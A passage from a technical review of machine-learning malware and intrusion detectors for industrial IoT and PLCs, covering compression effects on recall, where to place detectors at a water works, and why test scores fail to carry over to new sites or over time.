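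The comparison between the plain network types is much less trustworthy. The paper gives the LSTM's accuracy as 60%, about 80% and 98.7% in different places, and it first reports statistical significance tests but later says that nobody ran any. It is also unclear whether ten connections "in a row" were consecutive in time, since the researchers had picked 5,000 connections per class at random. If they were not, the LSTM had no real sequence to learn from.

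### Behaviour recorded while a program runs

The remaining option is to run the suspect file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm, and record what it does. The record is usually a list of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. A recurrent network can score this list the same way it scores a list of opcodes.

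Packing does little to hide malware from a detector that records system calls, because the program has to unpack itself to run. System-call records also carry over between processors better than opcodes do, since Linux offers largely the same system calls on all of them. But Durai Raju and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is being observed, or wait before doing anything. Purpose-built industrial malware may look for a particular model of PLC and do nothing if the sandbox doesn't have one.

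Running a file takes seconds or minutes and needs a spare computer that can imitate the right device. Qian and colleagues describe a method that instead measures a device's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions from outside, then uses software to convert the signal into something like the pictures above. This might suit a PLC because nobody has to install software on it, although someone has to fit a sensor to each one and record its normal operation.

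These designs are hard to compare fairly because much of the data is private. Qian and colleagues found that 47.8% of the papers they reviewed did not disclose their datasets and that only 31.9% made them fully public.

### What deep learning adds over decision trees

A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, is much simpler than any of these networks. Souza and Batista (2025) compared seven methods on 5,169 Linux files in *On the Use of Machine Learning for Modern IoT ELF Malware Detection*. The 3,306 malicious files, mostly Mirai and Gafgyt, came from a site where analysts share samples, and the 1,863 harmless ones were the standard programs of clean Linux systems. For each file, they recorded properties such as the size of its sections, the number of libraries it uses and whether it mentions sensitive system files. They also searched each file for the names of system calls,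 and they call this search dynamic analysis although they never ran the programs.

The random forest was the most accurate method, at 99.33%, and the neural network was the least accurate, at 87.95%. This was hardly a fair test of deep learning, because the network had only two hidden layers of ten units. XGBoost, another tree-based method, reached 90.98%, below logistic regression at 96.80%, so some of the differences probably come from how well each method was set up.

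Souza and Batista report a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.99 for the winning forest, which works out at an accuracy of about 97% on this mix of files. Half of the malicious files were built for ARM processors, and the harmless ones were all ordinary system tools. A forest could score well on these files by recognising standard Linux tools and flagging everything else, but it would then also flag a PLC vendor's own gateway software.

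The results of Zaro and of Alemayehu and colleagues, described earlier, also favour trees, at least for data that already come as a table of measurements. Liu and colleagues report the opposite, but the figures in their paper are inconsistent. When an expert has already chosen useful measurements, a deep network has little left to learn, so it is sensible to try a tree first.

The case for deep learning is stronger when no such table exists and the input is raw bytes or a long sequence. In the 2024 opcode experiments, some of the older methods stayed below 80% accuracy while the neural networks passed 90%. The neural networks also need more memory and computing time, which matters more on a gateway than on a server.

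### The memory a network needs

A network's size depends mostly on its parameters, the weights and biases learned during training. In a fully connected network with 16 inputs, layers of 16 and 8 units, and 2 outputs, each unit has one weight for each of its inputs, plus one bias.

| Step | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 inputs to 16 units | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 272 |
| 16 units to 8 units | 16 × 8 = 128 | 8 | 136 |
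| 8 units to 2 outputs | 8 × 2 = 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 400 | 26 | 426 |

Computers normally store each parameter in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the network's 426 parameters take 1,704 bytes, about 1.7 KB. At 8 bits they take 426 bytes. Engineers often keep the biases at 32 bits for accuracy, which brings the total to 504 bytes. One decision needs 400 multiplications. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* uses a fully connected network of this shape. Its four saved models were larger, at 4.7 to 7.9 KB, presumably because a saved file also describes the model's structure.

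An image model with a million parameters needs 4 MB at 32 bits per parameter and 1 MB at 8 bits. Designers of models for very small devices commonly aim for 250 to 500 KB, so even the 8-bit version is at least twice the size they aim for.

The image model also needs memory for its intermediate results. If its first layer applies eight filters to a 112 by 112 pixel image, it produces 8 × 112 × 112 = 100,352 numbers, or about 100 KB at 8 bits each. With 3 by 3 filters, that layer alone takes about 900,000 multiplications. The small network's intermediate results are a few dozen numbers.

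The small network seems to need so few computing resources partly because other software first reduces each connection to 16 numbers. That software has to keep a record of every open connection. If each record takes 100 bytes and the gateway has 1,000 connections open, the records take 100 KB of memory, nearly sixty times as much as the network itself.

### Shrinking a network, and what it does to recall

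Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, software can multiply each by 127 and round the result to a whole number that fits in 8 bits. A weight of 0.50 becomes 64, and dividing by 127 turns it back into 0.504. Weights originally stored in 32 bits then take up three quarters less memory.

Pruning removes the weights closest to zero and is usually followed by a little more training to adjust the rest. The share of memory saved is smaller than the share of weights removed, because the file has to record the position of each surviving weight. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, counts 8 bytes for each surviving weight, 4 for its value and 4 for its position, against 4 bytes for each weight in the full network. On that count, removing 80% of the weights saves 60% of the memory, and removing half saves nothing. Structured pruning avoids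 this problem by removing whole units.

Distillation trains a new, smaller "student" network to copy a large one, using the large network's scores instead of plain labels. The scores carry more information than the labels. For example, two files may both be labelled "malicious", but a score of 0.83 shows that one was a less obvious case than a file scored 0.99.

Quantisation to 8 bits seems to do little harm to detection. *A Quantized VAE-MLP Botnet Detection Model* (2025) found that converting a finished detector of botnet traffic had a negligible effect on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Biswas also saw no loss, but converted only the network's final layer. Quantisation does not always make a detector faster. In the tests reported in *A-THENA* (2026), which presents an intrusion detector for IoT devices, one recurrent network ran at 0.86 times its original speed after conversion. Total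 memory use also shrank less than the model did, because the software that runs the model takes a roughly fixed amount of memory.

Pruning can do much more damage, and the usual measures may not show it. Biswas trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 34 kinds of traffic in CICIoT2023, a public IoT dataset, and then removed 80% of the weights in every layer. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%, and the average F1 over the 34 classes fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Recall dropped seriously in 17 classes, and in one trained network it fell from 68% to zero for one type of flood.

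The problem began in the first layer, which has 64 filters of three weights each. Pruning left 38 of these 192 weights. About 35 filters kept at least one weight, and the other 29 or so no longer received any input. Random pruning would have left each filter at least one weight with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which corresponds to about 31 filters.

The pruned network classified only 0.88% of attacks as benign, down from 4.35% before pruning. Recall, counting any alarm on an attack as a success, therefore rose from about 95.7% to 99.1%. But the network was flagging nearly everything, including 82.1% of benign traffic. That false alarm rate was up from 32.1%, which was already far too high for a plant. The F1 for attack against benign still rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972, because benign traffic made up only about a twentieth of the test data, judging from these rates. Someone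 who checked only recall and F1 would have concluded that pruning had improved the detector.

Biswas avoided most of the damage by leaving the first layer's 192 weights alone and pruning the rest as before, which reduced the loss in average F1 from 0.271 to 0.013. A fully connected network, pruned to slightly fewer weights than the damaged one, also lost 0.013. The same failure appeared on a second public dataset, TON_IoT, so it is probably not specific to one recording.

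Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security*, combined all these methods on a public set of office-type traffic and cut a detector from 0.78 MB to 63.5 KB. In their summary, they mention the compression alongside a rise in recall from 46.7% to 93.85%, but the rise came from a better training schedule that they applied before compression. They report that the better compressed versions kept recall above 90%.

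At about 38 KB, the best of Park and colleagues' versions reached 99.2% accuracy and an F1 of 97.6%. At 14 KB, accuracy was still 93.5%, but F1 fell to 77.6%. Quantisation-aware training, which trains the network from the start with 8-bit rounding in place, raised that F1 to 86.7%. Park and colleagues give no recall for the 14 KB versions, and their F1 cannot describe attacks alone, because they list an F1 of 84.1% next to the early recall of 46.7%, which would cap the F1 for attacks at 64% even with perfect precision. They have not yet tested the detector on a real microcontroller, so the reported speed-up, from 1.89 to 0.48 milliseconds, may differ on a device in the field.

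### On the controller

The PLC at the water works is the hardest place to put a detector, although it seems the natural place because an attacker would most want to control it. A PLC works in a fixed cycle. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on proving that PLC programs are safe, gives the cycle's length as 1 to 100 milliseconds. At the start of each cycle, the PLC copies all its sensor readings at once so that they cannot change during a calculation.

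*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains that a watchdog timer aborts any cycle that exceeds its time limit. Many PLCs then stop and set their outputs to preset values. If the pump's PLC has a limit of 10 milliseconds and its program uses 7, a detector gets at most 3. The classifiers that Souza and Batista tested took 79 to 92 milliseconds per file on a far faster processor. Even a detector that fits within the limit may make the cycle length vary.

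Most PLCs also offer no way to install outside software. Unlike an office computer, a PLC typically runs only control programs from the maker's own engineering software. *SoK* (2024), a survey of PLC security, gives the example of Siemens controllers, which run proprietary code that Siemens' own tools produce. *SoK* (2020), an earlier survey, reports that memory layout and instruction sets differ between manufacturers, and even between models from one manufacturer. A security company would therefore have to rebuild and retest its detector for almost every controller, and would usually need the maker's cooperation.

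Engineers can get round this by writing a very small network in the PLC's own programming language, as part of the control program. The 426-parameter network needs only 400 multiplications, which the PLC could spread over ten cycles, 40 at a time. With 10-millisecond cycles, the detector would produce a result every tenth of a second, which is fast enough for a water tank that takes hours to fill. The network that Joshi and colleagues designed for PLC-class hardware takes the same general approach of checking the process from inside.

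A detector built into the control program has direct access to the sensor readings and pump commands, and encryption on the network does not affect it. It cannot examine files on the engineering workstation or traffic between other machines. An intruder with an engineer's password could also remove it by loading a new control program, probably without knowing it was there.

### On a gateway, a passive tap or a server

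Detectors that run outside the controller have looser limits. A passive tap copies the traffic on a cable or switch and sends the copy to a separate computer, which cannot send anything back. A detector can also run on a server in the plant or in a remote data centre. The table compares all the options for the water works.

| Place | Memory | Delay | What reaches the detector | If the detector crashes |
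|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Kilobytes, if any | Must fit in the spare part of a 1–100 ms cycle | Readings and commands of one process | The PLC may stop controlling the pump |
| Gateway | Tens of megabytes | A few milliseconds | Traffic that passes through the gateway | The link may fail, depending on the set-up |
| Passive tap | Whatever the attached computer has | None for the traffic, but alarms come after the message has arrived | A copy of the traffic at one point | Alarms stop and the process continues |
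| Server | Gigabytes | About 0.1 seconds per file, or minutes in a sandbox | Files, logs and traffic records that other machines send | Alarms stop, and machines waiting for a verdict may be held up |

The gateway figures come from a detector that Alemayehu and colleagues ran on a Siemens industrial gateway. Its small network and short decision tree can account for very little of its 31 MB. The rest was presumably the software needed to run them, the same fixed overhead that limited the savings in *A-THENA*.

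If traffic passes through the detector, engineers must decide in advance what happens when it fails. A gateway that "fails open" lets everything through unchecked, and one that "fails closed" cuts the operators off from the PLC. Most plants would choose to fail open, since being unable to monitor the tank is the more immediate danger. A detector that only inspects copies of the traffic still shares the gateway's processor and memory, so a fault could slow the traffic. Botnet malware also often infects gateways, and it could then switch the detector off.

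A tap avoids these problems because nothing in the plant depends on it. The attached computer can run a large neural network without pruning. But the detector cannot block anything, and it can examine only traffic that passes the tap. A tap between the operator screen and the PLC would record a forged command from the engineering workstation if the workstation's traffic crossed the same stretch of network, but it would miss anything that reached the PLC through a cellular modem.

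Servers suit file scanning and sandboxes, which need the most memory and time. Detection in a remote data centre adds network delay and stops working when an attack cuts the connection, so *IIoT Malware Detection Using Edge Computing and Deep Learning for Cybersecurity* proposes training large models remotely and running detection on equipment inside the factory. However, each device that holds a copy of the model is one more the plant has to update.

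For a plant like the water works, a tap next to the PLC and a file scanner on the site server would probably give the most protection for the least risk to the pumps. Neither needs a neural network small enough to run on a PLC, so the compression results matter mainly to plants that cannot install extra cables or computers at remote sites. If the tap's detector crashes, operators get no alarms and can't tell the failure from a quiet day, so someone should regularly send a harmless test message past the tap and check that an alarm follows.

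## Whether a high test score carries over to another site

The water works would usually receive a detector that is already trained, because a small utility has no malware collection and few attacks on record. The supplier will have trained it on traffic from another network, or on files from a public archive, and tested it on more of the same material. Several research groups have tested trained detectors on networks not used in training, and most of the detectors did badly. The causes are less clear, but they matter because a plant could address some of them.

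### Four small models on three networks

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* is the most direct test with industrial data. Hakim, Uddin and Anich trained four models small enough for a gateway: a decision tree at most ten levels deep, the 426-parameter network from the memory calculation above, a small convolutional network and a small LSTM. They used Edge-IIoTset for training, a public dataset from a testbed with 14 kinds of attack on IoT and industrial IoT devices. They then ran the models unchanged on two other public datasets: Gotham, with traffic from 104 IoT devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed.

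The datasets record different things, so the models could use only 16 yes-or-no inputs. Four cover TCP flags, the markers that open, acknowledge and close a connection, and four more give the protocol. The other eight describe the source and destination ports, the numbers a machine uses to direct a message to the right program (such as 502 for a PLC that uses Modbus). The models received one of four categories for each port instead of its exact number: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, or 49152 and above.

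On held-out Edge-IIoTset data, all four models had an F1 of about 0.97, and the tree and the fully connected network disagreed on 5 of 59,893 test items. The table shows the models' results on traffic from other computer networks, with each network's natural mix of attacks and benign traffic. The shares of benign traffic flagged are calculated from the accuracy and recall in the paper, and the last row gives the score of a program that flags everything.

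| Model | F1 on Edge-IIoTset | F1 on Gotham | Gotham: attacks / benign traffic flagged | F1 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | WUSTL: attacks / benign traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 57% / 56% | 0.134 | 98% / 99% |
| Fully connected | 0.972 | 0.253 | 58% / 36% | 0.104 | 74% / 99% |
| Convolutional | 0.971 | 0.192 | 46% / 39% | 0.102 | 73% / 98% |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 61% / 34% | 0.093 | 67% / 99% |
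| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 100% / 100% | 0.14 | 100% / 100% |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, none of the models beat the program that flags everything. All four were more likely to flag harmless traffic than attacks, so reversing their outputs would have made them right more often. On Gotham, the LSTM and the fully connected network could still partly distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, but at a site with 50,000 harmless connections a day, the LSTM would still raise about 17,000 false alarms.

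The LSTM was the best of the four on Gotham and the worst on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, and the tree did the opposite, so a plant could not have relied on either test alone to choose a model. Random variation in training does not explain the failure either. When Hakim and colleagues retrained each model five times, only the convolutional network's results on Gotham varied much.

Models that better resisted deliberate evasion did not also do better on a new network. When the researchers altered 100 Edge-IIoTset test items to get past each model, the LSTM and the fully connected network lost 0.88 of their accuracy, while the other two lost about 0.45. This was a single run on a small sample, though.

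The study's limits probably make the detectors look worse than a commercial product would. The detectors use only sixteen coarse inputs, which leave out most of the information in the traffic. Their accuracy on Edge-IIoTset was 97.2%, compared with the 99.54% its creators reported using the full set of measurements. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 has no TCP flags, so the researchers set those four inputs to zero, and nobody knows how much this contributed to the failure on that network. The Edge-IIoTset training traffic also contained almost no UDP, one of the two main protocols for carrying data on the internet, so the models could not learn what harmless UDP traffic looks like.

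### A sign that exists on only one network

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but has no lasting link to malicious behaviour. In the experiment by Arp and colleagues, for example, a Google Play address marked harmless apps. Hakim and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the decision tree and the fully connected network using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a verdict. Port categories took the top five places in both models. They accounted for 83% of the total contribution in the tree and 73% in the network.

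The tree relied most on a missing destination port as a sign of an attack. The port was missing in 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but in only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which came from two new networks.

Some attacks have no port because they use ICMP, the protocol for pings and similar messages, which doesn't use ports. But ICMP made up 11.5% of the training traffic, and about half of the traffic was attacks, so ICMP can account for at most about 23% of the attack records. The other missing ports may well result from how the dataset's files were put together, which would not help a detector recognise an intruder at a water works.

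Hakim and colleagues sorted the ports into categories because earlier researchers had found that a classifier could score highly on a popular benchmark from the destination port alone. In early trials with the exact port numbers, the tree and the LSTM also did much better on Edge-IIoTset than the other two models, and that advantage disappeared once all four had only categories. But the models then came to depend on the categories. The researchers treat this dependence as enough to explain why performance collapsed on the new networks. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the models without any port information.

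### The mix of attacks and benign traffic in the test

Hakim and colleagues ran each test on a new network twice, once on the natural mix of records (10.6% attacks on Gotham and 7.3% on WUSTL-IIoT-2021) and once on a "balanced" sample. Such studies usually use a balanced sample, which is meant to hold equal numbers of attack and benign records. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the decision tree flagged 97.6% of the attacks both times, but its F1 was 0.530 on the balanced sample and 0.134 on the natural mix.

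The same tree flags about 99% of benign traffic in both samples. Of every 100 records in the natural mix, about 7 are attacks, so the tree raises 7 correct alarms and 92 false ones. In the balanced sample, it raises about 36 correct alarms and 63 false ones per 100 records. Precision is five times higher there only because the researchers included a larger share of attacks. Even the 7% share in the natural mix is far more than a quiet plant would see.

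Those figures also show that the "balanced" samples were not balanced. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL-IIoT-2021 sample and about 10% of the Gotham one. This weakens the paper's finding that WUSTL-IIoT-2021 looked like the easier network in the balanced test and the harder one with the natural mix. A program that flagged everything would show the same reversal, with an F1 of 0.54 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 and 0.18 on Gotham in the "balanced" samples, and 0.14 and 0.19 in the natural ones. The reversal mostly reflects the share of attacks in each sample, which if anything strengthens the warning about balanced tests.

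An unusual mix of attack and benign records can also make a failed transfer look like a success. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained three simple models on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset, and on TON_IoT, which covers IoT and industrial IoT. A random forest was 95.1% and 99.8% accurate when tested on the dataset it was trained on, but 38.1% and 39.5% accurate when tested on the other. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, seemed to transfer better, with 77.8% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT. But judging by its precision and recall, the model flagged nearly all the records, including the benign ones, and about 78% of the TON_IoT records were attacks, so a model that flagged every record would have scored about the same.

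Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix of malicious and benign samples in a test, so a manager comparing two products tested on different mixes should ask for both figures.

### Malware that three instructions give away

File scanners also rely on shortcuts. For *Exposing the Cracks* (2025), Sanna, Canavese and colleagues collected 30,304 malicious Linux programs for 32-bit ARM processors from two public archives, MalwareBazaar and VirusShare. Their harmless examples were 65,112 programs from Debian, a free general-purpose version of Linux. They disassembled every file and counted only how often each type of instruction occurred, ignoring the order. They trained deliberately simple models on the oldest 75% of the files and tested them on the newest 25%.

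Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of harmless programs passed, so guessing scores 50%. By this measure, the models scored about 78% using only the count of a single instruction, *mlaeq*, and about 98% when the counts of *cmpcc* and *swi* were added.

The *swi* instruction asks the operating system for a service, such as opening a file or a connection. The average malicious file contained 34.5 of them and the average Debian file 0.04, although plenty of Debian programs open files and connections. The difference probably arises because botnet authors often copy the standard library, which is where these instructions mainly sit, into their program so that it will run on any device, whereas most Debian programs use the copy already on the system. Sanna and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the models learned to recognise programs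 that carry their own library, which is not malicious in itself.

Removing the telltale instructions would not solve the problem. Sanna and colleagues also tried the instructions that were worst at separating malware from harmless files. The worst 11 were useless, but a decision tree using the worst 20 was back up to about 97%. The two sets of files differ in so many small ways that a model can always use another difference, much as the traffic models switched from port numbers to port categories.

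Debian is a poor stand-in for the software on industrial devices. One project builds all of its packages with one set of tools, while a plant's gateways and controllers come from many manufacturers. More than three-quarters of the Debian files date from 2022, but a plant may run fifteen-year-old software. Many PLCs do not run Linux at all. The most serious problem is that makers of small devices often copy libraries into their programs, for the same practical reasons as botnet authors. A scanner trained on these files could therefore flag harmless vendor software, the same risk as with Souza and Batista's random forest, and miss malware built the way Debian builds its packages.

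The malicious half of the collection also has little variety. Mirai and Gafgyt account for about 96% of the files that Sanna and colleagues could assign to a family, although more than a third of the files had no family label. They suggest that public archives may over-represent one kind of malware, or that Linux malware may really be this uniform. The second explanation would be better news for a plant worried mainly about botnets, but neither is reassuring about malware written for one particular site.

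This affects much published work. Qian and colleagues found that five sources, including VirusShare, account for about 64.5% of all dataset use in the IoT malware studies they reviewed. Souza and Batista's 99.33% result comes from a similar pairing of files. A deep network trained on such files may learn more than three instruction counts, but a score of 98% would not be evidence of that.

### Near-copies of the test in the training data

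A score can also be too high because the test data contain near-copies of the training data, a fault known as leakage. In traffic datasets, it usually comes from the way researchers divide the records. They commonly shuffle all the connections, train on 70% of them and test on the other 30%. However, a single attack campaign, such as an hour of password guessing with one tool, can produce thousands of connections of almost the same size and timing. Even a campaign of ten connections would have only about a six in a million chance (0.3¹⁰) of falling entirely into the test set. Practically every campaign in the test set therefore also appears in the training data, and a model can score well by recognising those campaigns, although in use it will face new ones.

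Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, compared random splits with a stricter test on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of simulated office-type traffic. In the stricter test, Campos held out one whole campaign at a time and trained the models on the rest. A random forest's F1 was 0.997 with a random split and 0.519 in the stricter test. The best model in the stricter test, XGBoost, reached 0.596 and caught only 47% of the attack connections. When the models also had to name the type of attack, one found no infiltration and recognised 0.5% of the password guessing.

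The split probably does not account for the whole drop. Campos let the trees in the first random forest grow to any depth but limited them to ten levels or fewer in the stricter test, where the score was still rising with depth. The dataset was also faulty. When Campos repeated the stricter test on a version with corrected labels and connection records, XGBoost reached 0.949, so a detector can recognise a new campaign reasonably well when the data are sound. The random split gave 0.997 on the faulty data, so it could not have revealed the faults.

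Even 0.949 may overstate the detector's performance. Campos counts 230,869 scanning and infiltration records in the corrected data. Zaro started from the same release and removed exact duplicates and records with conflicting labels, which left fewer than 8,000 scanning and infiltration records. One repetitive kind of attack can therefore dominate a score that counts every record. Zaro's averages, which give each attack family equal weight, were only 23% to 76% for families left out of training.

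Splitting records by time does not fully prevent leakage when one campaign spans the split, because the later part of an attack usually looks much like the earlier part. Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the latest 30%, and detection of known attacks fell by less than four percentage points.

Holding out campaigns doesn't always lower the score. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest that Campos tested kept a balanced accuracy of 99.3% at telling attacks from benign traffic. The score dropped to 38.2% only when the model had to name the type of attack.

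Public datasets rarely label which records belong to the same campaign, so Campos had to use days to approximate campaigns for some attacks. The traffic is also not industrial, and the models in the stricter test are tree-based. The closest evidence from industrial recordings comes from Kus and colleagues, who left out one attack type at a time. When they did the reverse and trained on a single attack type, the detectors still did not generalise well to the others.

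Testing on separate campaigns does not expose shortcuts that the whole dataset shares. Several of the models that Campos trained on CIC-IDS2018, a later dataset from the same family, were surprisingly good at detecting cross-site scripting, an attack that hides a script in the text of a web page or form. The data contain only sizes, timings and similar measurements, not the text itself. Campos suspects that the models had learned something about how the laboratory staged the attack. If so, any campaign from that laboratory would carry the same traces of the staging, and only data from elsewhere could expose the shortcut.

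Models trained on one dataset and tested on the other gave erratic results, even though both datasets were made with largely the same attack tools. A random forest trained on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data, about as good as its score within the 2018 data. Trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, it had an F1 of 0.459. XGBoost, the best model in the stricter test on the 2017 data, detected only 24% of the 2018 attacks.

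### Retraining on the plant's own traffic

Designers can reply that nobody should install a detector without adjusting it to the site. Hakim and colleagues tested such adjustment on Gotham. They reserved half of the sample for testing and gave the models between 1% and 25% of the other half, with correct labels.

The decision tree gained nothing until it had the full 25%, or 14,805 records, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The LSTM rose to 0.585 with 2,961 records, then declined as it got more and ended at 0.429. The fully connected network rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network did not improve. Part of the tree's gain may come from the procedure, because the researchers rebuilt it from the original training data plus the local records, but gave the three networks a short extra round of training on the local records alone. Comparing the LSTM with the convolutional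 network is fairer, since both went through the same procedure. A plant could not safely assume that retraining works for whichever model it has bought.

The best of these results is still far below 0.97, and the retraining required labelled attacks. At the attack rate in the Gotham sample, 14,805 records would include about 1,500 attack records, far more than a water works has on file. If the split of the Gotham data also put parts of the same attacks in both the retraining and test sets, the scores after retraining are too high. Hakim and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the industrial control data on which the models had done worst.

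Some claims of generalisation assume that a new site has all the labelled data needed to train a detector. *Privacy-preserving intrusion detection in IoT smart homes* (2026) reports, under "cross-dataset generalization", that a design first tried on one dataset reaches 98.58% accuracy on Edge-IIoTset. But the researchers trained it from scratch on Edge-IIoTset, with labelled examples of 14 kinds of attack. The result is useful to a designer because it shows that the design works on two datasets, but a buyer can't use it to judge how well an already trained detector will work at a new plant.

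Training on data from many sites might spare each plant the work. *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks* (Bilal, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests this with federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only the changes in the model to a central server that combines them. This would suit utilities that do not want to share their traffic. Models trained on one of three IoT datasets lost up to 30 percentage points of F1 on the others, while a model trained jointly on all three reached 88–90% on each. However, each test set came from a dataset that had contributed to the training, so the result supports the use of local data. Showing that a pooled model works at a site that has contributed nothing would have required training on two datasets and testing on the third.

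Other methods try to work without labels from the new site. Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tests one on traffic from gas pipeline and water storage systems, which is much closer to a real plant's traffic than office traffic is. The method takes labelled traffic from one system and unlabelled traffic from the other, and reduces both to the same number of measurements. It then groups similar records within each system and pairs every group in the new system with the nearest group in the old one. Finally, it adjusts the measurements to bring paired groups closer together and trains a classifier on the old system's labels. Wang reports accuracy up to 49% higher than that of five comparison methods, with the grouping step adding up to 26% on some tasks.

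This is the most promising answer to missing labels, although "up to" figures describe the best case and a detector that beats weak methods can still be weak. The pairing step is also risky because it gives every group in the new system a partner, whether or not a good one exists. If a vendor's remote maintenance is nearest to a group of attacks from the other plant, the method will pull the two together and the classifier will tend to label the maintenance as an attack. The reverse mistake would hide an attack, and without local labels nobody would notice either mistake.

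A plant could also train a detector only on its own benign traffic, which is plentiful, to flag whatever looks different. OT traffic is regular, which helps. But Kus and colleagues point out that detectors trained this way generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms than those also trained on attacks. Zaro tried two such detectors on office-type data, and neither closed the gap on unseen attack families.

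### Richer measurements

Designers also reply that 16 yes-or-no inputs are too few for any detector to work well, and that the seven shared measurements Hossain and colleagues used are not much better. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang (2026) ran a fairer test in *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection*. They processed the raw traffic of four IoT datasets, including Edge-IIoTset, with each of three standard tools: Argus, Zeek and CICFlowMeter. Each tool produces its own full set of measurements, so they did not have to limit the inputs to those that different tools share. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which can identify a network. They then trained four kinds of model on each dataset in turn and tested them on the other three.

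Guerra-Manzanares and Huang tested four models, none of them a deep network. On the dataset used for training, accuracy was about 0.9 with Argus and CICFlowMeter. With Zeek, it was nearly perfect for the tree-based models and below 0.8 for the others. On other datasets, average accuracy was about 0.5 with all three tools, and the models usually flagged most of the attacks but also much of the benign traffic. Adjusting the alarm threshold for the new network might have removed some of these false alarms, but Guerra-Manzanares and Huang did not do so.

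Bilal and colleagues found a similar problem with deep networks. Their models used 40 measurements and no ports or addresses, but still lost up to 30 points of F1, which suggests that port categories are only part of the problem. The loss was much smaller than the one Hakim and colleagues found, so richer measurements may well help, although the two studies define F1 differently and only partly share datasets. Zaro used 82 measurements and stayed on the same network, yet detection of new attack families still fell sharply.

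Which measurements a detector uses seems to matter more than how many. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang found that the state of a connection, such as whether the other machine ever answered, was among the three most influential measurements in both Argus and Zeek, on the original network and on new ones. That makes sense because a Mirai infection looking for victims will leave unanswered connections on any network, while packet sizes and header lengths depend more on the local equipment. Guerra-Manzanares and Huang recommend building detectors on how connections behave, which is sensible for botnets but would do little against forged commands sent to a PLC over a normal connection.

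Models carried over better between some pairs of datasets than others. With Zeek's measurements, models trained on malware traffic from an office-like network worked fairly well on a smart-home testbed. Scores on the training network were high for nearly every dataset, so they did not predict which pairs would work. A utility can find out whether a detector will work only by testing it on its own traffic.

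## How detectors age, and what slows it

A detector's test result on the utility's own traffic holds for the month tested. Concept drift, the change over time that makes a trained detector less accurate, can begin on the day of installation. Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, distinguish two kinds. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes but the correct verdict for any particular input stays the same, as when a gateway starts sending longer status messages. In real drift, the correct verdict for an input changes, and so does P(y|x), the chance that input x is malicious. For example, a nightly connection from a maintenance company is harmless while the company has a contract and worrying after the contract ends. Both kinds can happen at once.

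### What changes in a plant

Most studies of drift measure the effect of new malware. Variants of a known family change a detector's inputs only a little, and Zaro's experiments suggest that detectors handle small changes far better than new families. Harmless software also changes, and in a plant this may cause as much trouble as new malware does.

New firmware and new devices change normal traffic. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from 21 types of consumer device, including cameras, speakers and smart plugs, in a laboratory for more than two years. They trained a random forest to recognise each type from 22 measurements of its traffic. This task differs from finding malware but uses similar measurements. With three months of training data, the model's average F1 across the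 device types was 0.974. They then left the model unchanged for two years, and its score began to fall after about six months and partly recovered late in the second year. Recall held steady for six device types, declined for eleven, and dropped and then recovered for the other four.

A malware detector trained on industrial devices could start raising false alarms after a legitimate update. Plants update firmware less often than smart speaker makers do, so device behavior probably drifts more slowly, but it may change abruptly when a plant replaces a gateway or a PLC.

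Production changes have a similar effect. Suppose the water works has always kept its tank between 2 and 4 metres, and managers start filling it to 4.5 metres before hot weekends. The MinMax detector, which learns each sensor's usual range, would raise an alarm every time unless its margin covered the extra half metre. The pattern would return each summer, making it an example of reoccurring drift, one of the four shapes that *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists, along with sudden, gradual and incremental drift. The plant knows about these changes in advance, so an engineer can plan the retraining along with them.

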